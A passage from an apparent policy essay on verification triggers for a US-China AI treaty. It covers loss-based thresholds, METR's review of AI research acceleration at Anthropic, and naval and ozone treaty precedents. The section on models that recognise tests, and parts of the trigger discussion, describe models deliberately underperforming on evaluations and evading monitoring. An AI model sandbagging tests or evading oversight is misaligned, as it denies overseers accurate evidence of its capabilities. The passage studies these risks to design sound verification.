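Developers can also change a model's loss without changing what it can do. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,200. The second model's average loss is 0.67, beyond Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and defenders of the proposal reply that such adjustments are easy.

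Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any test containing a Z, because it would give the correct token zero probability. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read training code and datasets, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Under a treaty, a government that feared inspectors would want its models to look weaker than they were, while one that wanted to inspect its rival's data centres could have a laboratory train a model specially for the test, to set off the trigger.

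The remaining drawback is that developers under a cap would, as Lorica explains, have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the time to find better training methods. Any methods they could not yet use would pile up. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal this backlog, or that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives more time and companies could amend a flawed standard later.

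This last problem would be smaller if the trigger only changed a detection requirement. Laboratories could cross the line and continue their work, so they would have less reason to switch methods. Their government might still press them to stay above the line to keep inspectors out.

### Using several measures

Anthropic would rather combine measures. According to oaoage, the company wants to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The research speed-up is the most relevant to whether a hidden project could be decisive, because it measures the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. METR has already tried to estimate this speed-up inside Anthropic. Evasion of monitoring is more relevant to the danger that a model escapes its owner's control.

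If a treaty uses several measures, the governments also have to decide how many must show an acceleration before the limits tighten. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models, three of its measures showed one and the fourth did not. The fourth gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions. A treaty's limits would have tightened if it required an acceleration on any one measure, but not if it required one on all four.

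Suppose each of three measures has a 70% chance of going off when it should, and a 5% chance each year of going off when it should not. If they err independently, requiring any one of them catches 97% of real dangers but gives a false trigger in 14% of years. Requiring all three almost eliminates false triggers but catches only 34% of real dangers. Requiring two catches 78% and gives a false trigger in less than 1% of years, which looks like a good compromise. Real measures would do worse, because they would all test the same few models and tend to fail together.

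### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a delay instead of a permanent limit. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself. After training a much stronger model, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

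Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei says the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

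Critics think the proposed waiting periods are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers carry on working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

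Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, so waits of 14 days each would add up to 12 weeks.

Others fear that any wait would let China take the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) answers that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which a short delay would not remove. That is a fair reply about a race between known laboratories, but it is less reassuring about a covert project, which would ignore the wait and could use the time to catch up.

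In a treaty, a wait might be most useful for giving inspectors time. If a declared model crossed the trigger, its owner could not use it for research while the two governments checked the result. Dean and Larsen say the audited computing logs they propose could also show whether a company had kept to the delay.

### Whether inspections would come in time

Suppose the two governments need three months to certify that a model has crossed the trigger and nine more to install new inspections. The stricter requirement then takes effect a year after the trigger, so it protects a country only if decisive gains take longer than that to follow. For anyone who expects them within six months, this adaptive standard offers no more protection than the lax one.

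A year is also the minimum, because inspectors still need time to find something. If they make one finding every six months on average, they need nearly ten more months for an 80% chance of catching a project, or about 22 months in all. Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If he is right, there is at least a one-in-three chance that a trigger going off today would be too late.

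Governments can set the trigger earlier or prepare the inspections in advance. The table shows the trigger loss needed for inspections to start by the time a model's loss reaches 0.70, if loss keeps falling at either of METR's two rates. It assumes inspectors could switch on already installed equipment within a month.

| Arrangement | Delay after the trigger | Trigger at the 2022–2025 pace | Trigger at the 2026 pace |
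|---|---|---|---|
| Certify, then install | 12 months | 0.722 | 0.856 |
| Certify while installing | 9 months | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Install in advance, certify, switch on | 4 months | 0.707 | 0.752 |

OpenAI's models have already passed the first two triggers set for the 2026 pace. Only inspections installed in advance could still wait for a trigger, and the wait would be short because one model has reached about 0.76. If the fast pace does not last, an early trigger would expose secrets to inspectors too soon. At the old pace, a trigger at 0.856 would go off seven years before a model reached 0.70, and inspectors would spend most of that time learning secrets unnecessarily. A trigger at 0.752 would go off less than two and a half years before a model reached 0.70.

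Installing equipment before using it also makes it less dangerous to start with loose limits. Cankaya's network devices, which record a fingerprint of each computing task, could run from the first day of a treaty while the fingerprints stayed locked in the data centre. After the trigger, the owner would have to hand over the fingerprints, and inspectors could check work done months earlier. The owner would have a long time to tamper with the devices, so inspectors would have to test them regularly. A host government might also doubt assurances that installed equipment was switched off.

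Some measures cannot wait for a trigger. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, but if nobody recorded where it went, a later rule will not help them find it. Chip tracking would therefore have to start when the treaty does. It exposes much less than visits to military data centres would.

The alternative is to slow research until the inspections are ready. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They would use that year to set up something more durable. A year would be just long enough to cover the delay in the first row of the table. A 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would cover the three months of certification but not the nine months of installation. Neither measure would slow a covert project, except by giving it fewer new discoveries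 to copy.

### Evidence that stays hidden

All these measures come from models that companies declare and test. A covert project would not publish loss figures or submit models, so its progress would never set off a trigger directly.

Public evidence can still give good warning if the covert project is behind. A covert project with 1/200th of the open projects' computing power for research, as in Plan A's scenario, would depend largely on methods the open projects had published. Declared models would usually reach a dangerous level first, so the requirement would tighten while the covert project was still catching up.

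The warning fails if the covert project has a method that nobody else knows. A government that discovered a much more efficient way to train AI could keep it from its declared laboratories. Loss at those laboratories would keep falling slowly, so the detection requirement would stay loose just when a small hidden cluster had become most dangerous. Unused research can have a similar effect, because someone with the same chips could use it to build a better model than the best declared one.

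A halt like the one MIRI drafted would make this worse, because the measure would stop changing while a covert project continued. MIRI's proposed agency would test models within the limits, but those tests would only partly make up for this.

Governments could add triggers that do not depend on declared models, such as a large number of chips missing from the register or a credible report from a whistleblower. These would respond to signs of a hidden project, but they are easier to dispute than a test score. The treaty could also reverse the default, so that the requirement tightened on a fixed date unless both governments certified that the measures were still below their triggers. A missing result would then lead to more inspection. But either government could force the stricter rules on the other by refusing to certify an honest result, and a government confident that its own project was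 well hidden might have good reason to do so.

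## Whose capability evidence both sides would believe

An adaptive standard tightens when both governments accept that AI has passed an agreed threshold. If they read the same evidence differently, one will demand inspections that the other thinks the treaty does not yet require. Seismologists from rival blocs took two decades to learn to monitor nuclear tests together. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its research data, and the two organizations still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

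### How seismologists built a shared system

On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. Sweden had submitted two working papers on the subject that March, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. Both Cold War blocs and neutral countries sent scientists. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired the twenty-first session, described in the group's *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Twenty-First Session* (1986). Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR was scientific secretary for the group's whole existence, and he recounts its work in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, written with Mykkeltveit and Kværna. By August 1991 the group had met 32 times, about twice a year, including during long periods when no one was negotiating a ban.

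The group ran three large trials. In 1984, participants exchanged simple measurements from their seismographs, such as the arrival times of waves. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. The third trial began full operation in January 1995 with a single data centre. *GSETT 3*, a paper from the planning stage, calls it an unprecedented global effort to test the rapid collection, distribution and processing of seismic data under realistic conditions. The trials showed that stations run by many governments could work as one system, and let the scientists find its faults before anyone's security depended on it. The network later built for the test ban grew out of this work and added sensors for sound in the air and sea and for radioactive traces.

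Rivals probably accepted the results because their own scientists had helped to design the system, and anyone who doubted another country's reading of a tremor could analyse the recordings again. It probably also helped that the recordings revealed few secrets, and that the group studied what the instruments could do and left governments to decide whether that was good enough. When the conference finally told its negotiators to draft a ban, it instructed them to take the group's work into account, according to the mandate reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

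Shared instruments did not produce unanimous support for the treaty. The Geneva talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus the conference's rules required, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September. The treaty has still not entered into force, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

AI progress is harder to measure in this way because the best evidence of a laboratory's progress also shows competitors how it makes that progress. There has also been at most one acceleration in AI research to practise on, whereas seismologists could practise on thousands of earthquakes a year.

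### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

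The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. METR found that the company's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From all its evidence, most of METR's team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

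Outsiders had less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that the scores of newer internal models make that reading untenable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Epoch AI's own testing showed no recent acceleration as late as August.

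METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to judge the same risk.

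METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

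Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A company can do that when it has invited the evaluator in, but under a treaty that limited capability research, dropping such a check would look like a violation.

### Whether progress had doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of capability progress, measured at the earlier pace, in a single year, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. The earlier pace includes the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI.

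According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

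The disagreement was narrow. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by July. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so "less than two" and "plausibly two" could describe the same evidence. Others could reasonably conclude that the company had already crossed the line, as Ajeya Cotra did in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) after reading the public assessment. Cotra was a METR employee but had not worked on the project or seen the redacted evidence.

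Anthropic was changing its own position at the same time, in documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 2 November, the company said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the 10 November filing covers where the research is heading.

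The company had a good reason to rely on expectations. It admits in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, and a treaty based on test results would have the same problem. But outsiders can check forecasts even less easily than scores. Anthropic does not say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A government would find it hard to open its military data centres on the basis of an American company's unpublished forecast.

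Even actions can be hard for outsiders to interpret. When Amodei announced new restraint on 30 November, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) described a delay in training, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference is important to a rival worried about AI-driven research, because a company can use a model in its laboratory without releasing it.

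### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

METR and Anthropic wanted to cooperate, and both think automated research could be dangerous. The United States and China would have less patience with each other. They would need to agree in advance on many choices that METR could make for itself.

The choice of models alone moved METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% quicker than the average, for example, progress at 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest. Negotiators can most easily agree on the models and baseline before either side knows which choice will favor it.

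The two governments would have to keep renegotiating the tests, though. Models now answer so many of the questions in Anthropic's tests correctly that further progress barely shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A seismograph from 1976 would still record an explosion today, but an AI test may be useless after a year or two, and the governments could dispute each replacement.

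The treaty also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose its trigger is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the evidence is METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

| Rule | Outcome on METR's figures |
|---|---|
| Tighten if the best estimate is at least 2 | No change |
| Tighten only if the whole interval is above 2 | No change |
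| Tighten unless the whole interval is below 2 | Stricter requirement |

A government that fears a decisive covert project will want the third rule, and one that fears spies will want the second. As a compromise, they could adopt the medium detection requirement whenever the interval includes 2, and switch to the strict or lax one only when it doesn't. Given the losses in the earlier negotiation table, the medium standard is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of decisive gains between 10% and 79%, and ambiguous evidence will leave many people in that range.

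Under this compromise, a government could avoid the strict requirement by supplying as little data as possible, since less data generally means a wider interval. The treaty could close this loophole by treating a refusal to hand over agreed data as if the line had been crossed. Inspectors would then have to distinguish refusals from unintentional gaps, such as a test that no longer works.

### Who keeps the data

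Every participant in the seismic trials could get the recordings. AI companies will not agree to share capability measurements that widely, because the ones METR found most useful were largely the ones Anthropic thought would help its competitors.

The two governments could instead hold the evidence in joint custody. Each company would deposit its test scores and training records in a sealed computer system that both governments had inspected. Analysts from both countries would run an agreed program on the records and take away only the result. Companies would have to deposit records as they produced them, because they could alter records submitted after a dispute began. Each government would keep a digital fingerprint of every file to detect later changes. Fingerprints can't detect a record that was false from the start, so inspectors would need to check some records against the machines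 and people that produced them.

The drawback is that a sealed program can use only evidence that negotiators thought of beforehand. METR learned a good deal by asking researchers how to interpret the numbers. One said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. A treaty could also allow interviews, but only if the two governments accepted that their officials might form different impressions.

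The date of the evidence also matters, because a trigger based on public releases would take effect only after a new model had already been helping to build the next one. METR was able to use the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which can be well before any public release and is the only availability date for models the company never releases.

### Models that recognise tests

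Seismic monitoring doesn't change the explosion it measures, but recent AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and some have behaved differently when they could tell. A model might do badly on purpose if it inferred that a good result would lead to restrictions.

Suppose a treaty's trigger is a 50% success rate on a set of research tasks, and the best model scores 36%. Both governments believe that the model succeeds half as often when it recognises that a task is a test. If one government thinks it recognises 80% of the tasks as tests, it will calculate a true success rate of 60%, above the trigger. If the other thinks it recognises 20%, it will calculate 40%, below the trigger. They will then disagree about whether the model has reached the trigger, even though they agree on its score and on the effect of recognition.

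METR didn't run the unreleased models, so it could not look for this in them directly, but a treaty's evaluators would have to. They could hide test tasks among real work, or compare the model's scores with records of what it had achieved in the laboratory's own research. They could also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities it had not shown. None of these methods is certain to work, and the last requires access to the model itself, which is a company's most closely guarded secret.

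The questions must also stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. Each country could write half of them and keep its half sealed until the day of the test. If American models did much better on the American half than on the Chinese half, and Chinese models did not, Beijing would have reason to suspect a leak. Washington could check Chinese models the same way.

### Plans for shared evaluation

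Researchers from the two countries have started working on the problem together. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. It examines how to turn general aims for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

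Turning aims into checkable claims is the right place to start. Experts can argue at length over whether "AI is not yet speeding up AI research dangerously", but they can check whether "the agreed program gives a figure below 2 for the models on this list". Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The Group of Scientific Experts had government backing from the start, whereas Shih and colleagues can show that Chinese and American specialists are able to agree on a text but cannot open a laboratory themselves.

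The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to build the verification technology. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI. The consortium would coordinate shared hardware for experiments, prize competitions and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It argues that concrete thresholds could help people compromise even if they expect different amounts of acceleration, and the same argument supports an adaptive standard.

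The consortium could produce the working prototypes that AI verification lacks, but it is less likely to produce evidence that China believes. American companies would help to design the equipment, and the same set of proposals calls for tighter chip controls, a longer American lead over China and more intelligence collection on foreign AI. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a monitoring device from this programme also served those other goals. IFP recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures and write guidelines for managing rapid progress. But if Chinese engineers joined only at that stage, they would be judging a finished American design, whereas Moscow ran its own data centre in the seismic trials.

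It is also unclear who would send the Chinese engineers, since CAISI has no exact Chinese equivalent. One candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025 as a network of institutions rather than a single agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Foreign researchers already know some of the network's scientists, but it may not be able to commit the government to anything. A ministry could, but the officials it sent might be less free to admit that a test had gone badly. The Shanghai laboratory has the technical skill, but it develops AI models and would be helping to judge its own field. CAISI has a similar problem, since the companies it tests would help to run the consortium.

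The seismologists' example suggests that the two countries don't need matching agencies. Each government could name a team of experts from any institution, and a third country with its own expertise could provide the chair, as Sweden did for the seismic group. The teams could begin with models anyone can already download. They would run the same tests on these models and compare scores, then fit trends to the same list of past models and see whether they agreed about when progress had accelerated. This would expose no secrets and need no treaty. If the teams couldn't agree about old models, their governments would know not to base a detection requirement on assessments of new ones.

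## Conditional clauses in naval and ozone treaties

Even if American and Chinese experts learn to trust the same test, their governments may expect different results from it over the life of a treaty. This difference can make agreement easier, because a government may accept terms it dislikes if they apply only in a future it thinks unlikely. The naval powers put conditional clauses of this kind into their treaties in the 1930s, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has had them since 1987.

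### A treaty as a bet

Business negotiators call this kind of deal a contingent contract. If the seller of a company expects fast growth and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a low price now and a further payment if sales reach a set level. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe such an agreement as a bet that builds on the negotiators' different expectations.

Suppose a sceptical government sees a 5% chance that AI will reach an agreed trigger during a treaty's life, and a worried one sees a 40% chance. A treaty with lax inspections is worth 3 to the sceptical government, but it would lose 20 in secrets under strict inspections. The worried government counts a lax treaty as a loss of 5 because of the false confidence it would create. Strict inspections would be worth 30 to the worried government if AI reaches the trigger and nothing otherwise. The table gives the average value of each treaty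 to each government, using that government's own forecast, with 0 for no treaty.

| Terms | Sceptical government | Worried government |
|---|---|---|
| Lax throughout | 3 | −5 |
| Strict throughout | −17 | 7 |
| Strict only after the trigger | 2 | 7 |

Only the conditional treaty is better than no treaty for both governments, and it works because they disagree about how likely the trigger is. The sceptical government will sign if it thinks the chance is below 15%, and the worried government will sign if it thinks the chance is above about 17%. If better research persuaded both that the chance was 16%, neither would sign.

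Kray and colleagues argue that negotiators are less likely to find such deals when their accountability and their concern for the relationship are out of balance. Diplomats who answer to a suspicious legislature and barely know their counterparts may well be in that position.

### The escalator clause of 1930

In London in April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits, so the three wanted protection in case an outsider built too many ships. Article 21, which Papers Past reproduces, became known as the escalator clause. It let a party exceed its limits without the others' approval if, "in the opinion of that Party", an outsider's new construction materially affected its security. The party first had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate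 increase in the same type of ship.

The US State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936 shows how one increase led to the next. In July, Britain invoked the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers beyond its limit. The United States did the same "very reluctantly", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan wanted to keep extra submarines as well as destroyers, which alarmed Britain. The United States replied that Japan could not substitute submarines for destroyers without invoking the clause itself. In December, Japan invoked it to keep 15,598 tons of submarines, and the United States claimed a matching increase. Britain meanwhile invoked the clause again for cruisers, and the other two responded.

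Article 21 required a threat from an outside power's new ships, but a Japanese diplomat cited only the needs of national defence "in the present international situation". American officials did not object, and their reply, attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. In practice, a government could meet the condition by declaring that it was met.

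The damage was small because the three navies were mostly keeping old ships and the treaty was about to expire. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be more dangerous. If either government could demand strict inspections whenever it felt threatened, the other would have to expect them from the first day.

### Japan's silence in 1938

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Two months later the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

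Japan did not accept, and the limit rose without a vote. The change came too late for Britain. The historian Matthew Wright explains on Navy General Board that the British had to order guns for their 1937 battleships by late 1936, so they built three more ships with 14-inch guns. The Americans were on a different schedule and could fit 16-inch guns. Even an automatic clause can favour whichever side is better prepared when it takes effect.

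The tonnage limit had a different safeguard, in Article 25. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, any party could depart from them as far as its security required. That party had to give notice and reasons, then consult the others for three months on how to keep the departure small.

By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships, and on 5 February they asked Japan about it. In its note, printed in Papers Past, Britain warned that it would take silence or an inadequate answer to mean that Japan was exceeding the limits. Hansard (1938) records the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, telling Parliament that Japan refused a week later to give the information. In its reply, quoted in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan saw "no logical reasoning" in drawing that conclusion from a refusal.

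The conclusion was correct. Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, three months earlier. But nobody could prove it. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship beyond the limits. The French could not confirm one either, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*.

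American officials disagreed about what to do without proof. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, the diplomat Norman Davis preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances but would free a country only from that year's declared building plans. The navy wanted Article 25, which would lift the size limits for the rest of the treaty's term. Hull also thought Article 26 was legally safer but accepted the navy's choice. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the three governments "no alternative" but to accept the reports of larger ships.

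Formal talks began on 31 March. Hull wanted no upper limit, while Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its dockyards could not take much wider ships. On 30 June they settled on 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. The British navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on, according to Hansard. Britain said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present. France had already said it would stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher, as Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported.

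The clause therefore loosened the limit by 29% but preserved an agreement. American designers had begun with sketches of ships above 49,000 tons, so the new ceiling may have had some effect. A year earlier, British officials had feared that invoking an escalator clause would bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to the US State Department. But Germany signed a parallel protocol, Italy joined in December, and Britain did not renounce the treaty until war broke out in September 1939. The clause did not restrain Japan, though, and Japanese naval circles cited it to justify the bigger ships Japan was already building.

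An AI treaty could copy the British rule of treating silence as a sign of concealment, since governments will rarely have proof of a covert project. The rule worked in 1938 because Japan was hiding something. Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM looked much the same from outside, but the same inference was wrong in that case.

### Tightening the ozone rules

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* began in 1987 with modest limits on CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to cut consumption to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to the US government's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. This final cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep it in force.

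The parties could also tighten the rules as the science improved. *Article 6*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires them to review the controls at least every four years, with reports from expert panels. UNEP's *Article 2* then lets them adjust the limits on any substance the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

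Countries don't have to ratify an adjustment, but they do have to ratify an amendment, which is required to add a new substance. The parties adopted one of each in London in 1990. The *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* noted that for the European Community "only the amendment needs to be approved". According to UNEP, the adjustment took effect in 1991 and the amendment in 1992.

The London adjustment replaced the 50% cut with a complete end to CFC consumption from 2000. The text, published in a British treaty series from the FCDO (1991), also scheduled a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the phase-out. At Copenhagen that year, the parties moved the date to 1996 and set an interim limit of 25% from 1994, as *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* shows. By 2011 the parties had cut total consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, according to UNEP's *Success in the making*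 (2012).

The ozone rules were easier to agree on than AI inspections would be for military rivals. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. A government that cheated gained some cheap refrigerant but no power over its neighbours. Monitors also didn't need to detect cheating quickly. Someone resumed making a banned CFC in about 2012, and although scientists didn't report the rise in emissions until 2018, there was still time to stop it.

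The two-thirds voting rule would not work between two rivals, because both would have to agree. The United States and China could give votes to other countries, but neither is likely to let a majority decide who inspects its military data centres.

Drafters of an AI treaty could more easily borrow advance ratification. The US Senate took 16 years to consent to the 1974 limit on underground tests, which is too long a delay for any AI trigger. If legislatures approved both the lax and the strict inspections at the start, a trigger could switch between them without a new vote. The Senate might refuse to approve strict inspections in advance, but it would be rejecting the conditional treaty before either country had relied on it.

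### Reviews, expiry dates and exits

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why states choose one kind of flexibility over another. Her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its benefits. They can sign for a limited term, see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. This is worthwhile if they are very uncertain about the division and another negotiation would not be very burdensome. It is less useful if random events make it hard to tell what the agreement itself has done.

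Koremenos applies the model to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but countries such as Italy and West Germany would not renounce nuclear weapons permanently until they had seen how the treaty worked. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference on whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.

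The treaties here offer four ways to allow for change.

| Provision | Example | What one unhappy government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | The 1936 gun limit | Nothing, unless it leaves or breaks the treaty |
| Scheduled review | Ozone assessments at least every four years | Argue and vote, or use a veto if there are only two parties |
| Expiry date | The 1936 naval treaty, due to end in 1942 | Refuse to renew |
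| Right to withdraw | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice | Leave |

Reviews and expiry dates are useful when nobody can say in advance what evidence will matter. The ozone negotiators of 1987, for example, did not have to predict what their scientists would find. But in a two-party treaty, a government with something to hide can block a change at a review or let the monitoring lapse at expiry. Automatic changes avoid this, though negotiators have to choose the right measure years ahead.

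An AI treaty could combine the naval and ozone approaches, with an automatic trigger for stricter inspections and a yearly review to replace tests that no longer work. If the parties could not agree on a replacement, the old trigger would stay in force. A right to withdraw is probably unavoidable, but withdrawal should require enough notice for the other side to respond. The three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be far too short if a hidden cluster could finish its work in that time.

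### Collecting from the winner

Countries could largely carry out the naval and ozone clauses on their own. When the battleship limit rose, each navy needed only its own shipyards, and when the CFC limit fell, each country could close its own factories. But stricter AI inspections require a government to let its rival in when it has the most reason to refuse.

Once AI reaches the trigger in the invented treaty, the sceptical government still gains 3 from the treaty but would lose 20 by admitting inspectors, so it is better off leaving. The worried government should foresee this before signing. Even if a refusal would do it no harm beyond the missing inspections, the treaty is worth signing only if it sees at least a 42% chance that the inspectors will get in.

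News that AI has advanced faster than expected might change the sceptic's mind. It will also make a government want to inspect its rival more closely, but it makes the government's own secret project look more valuable.

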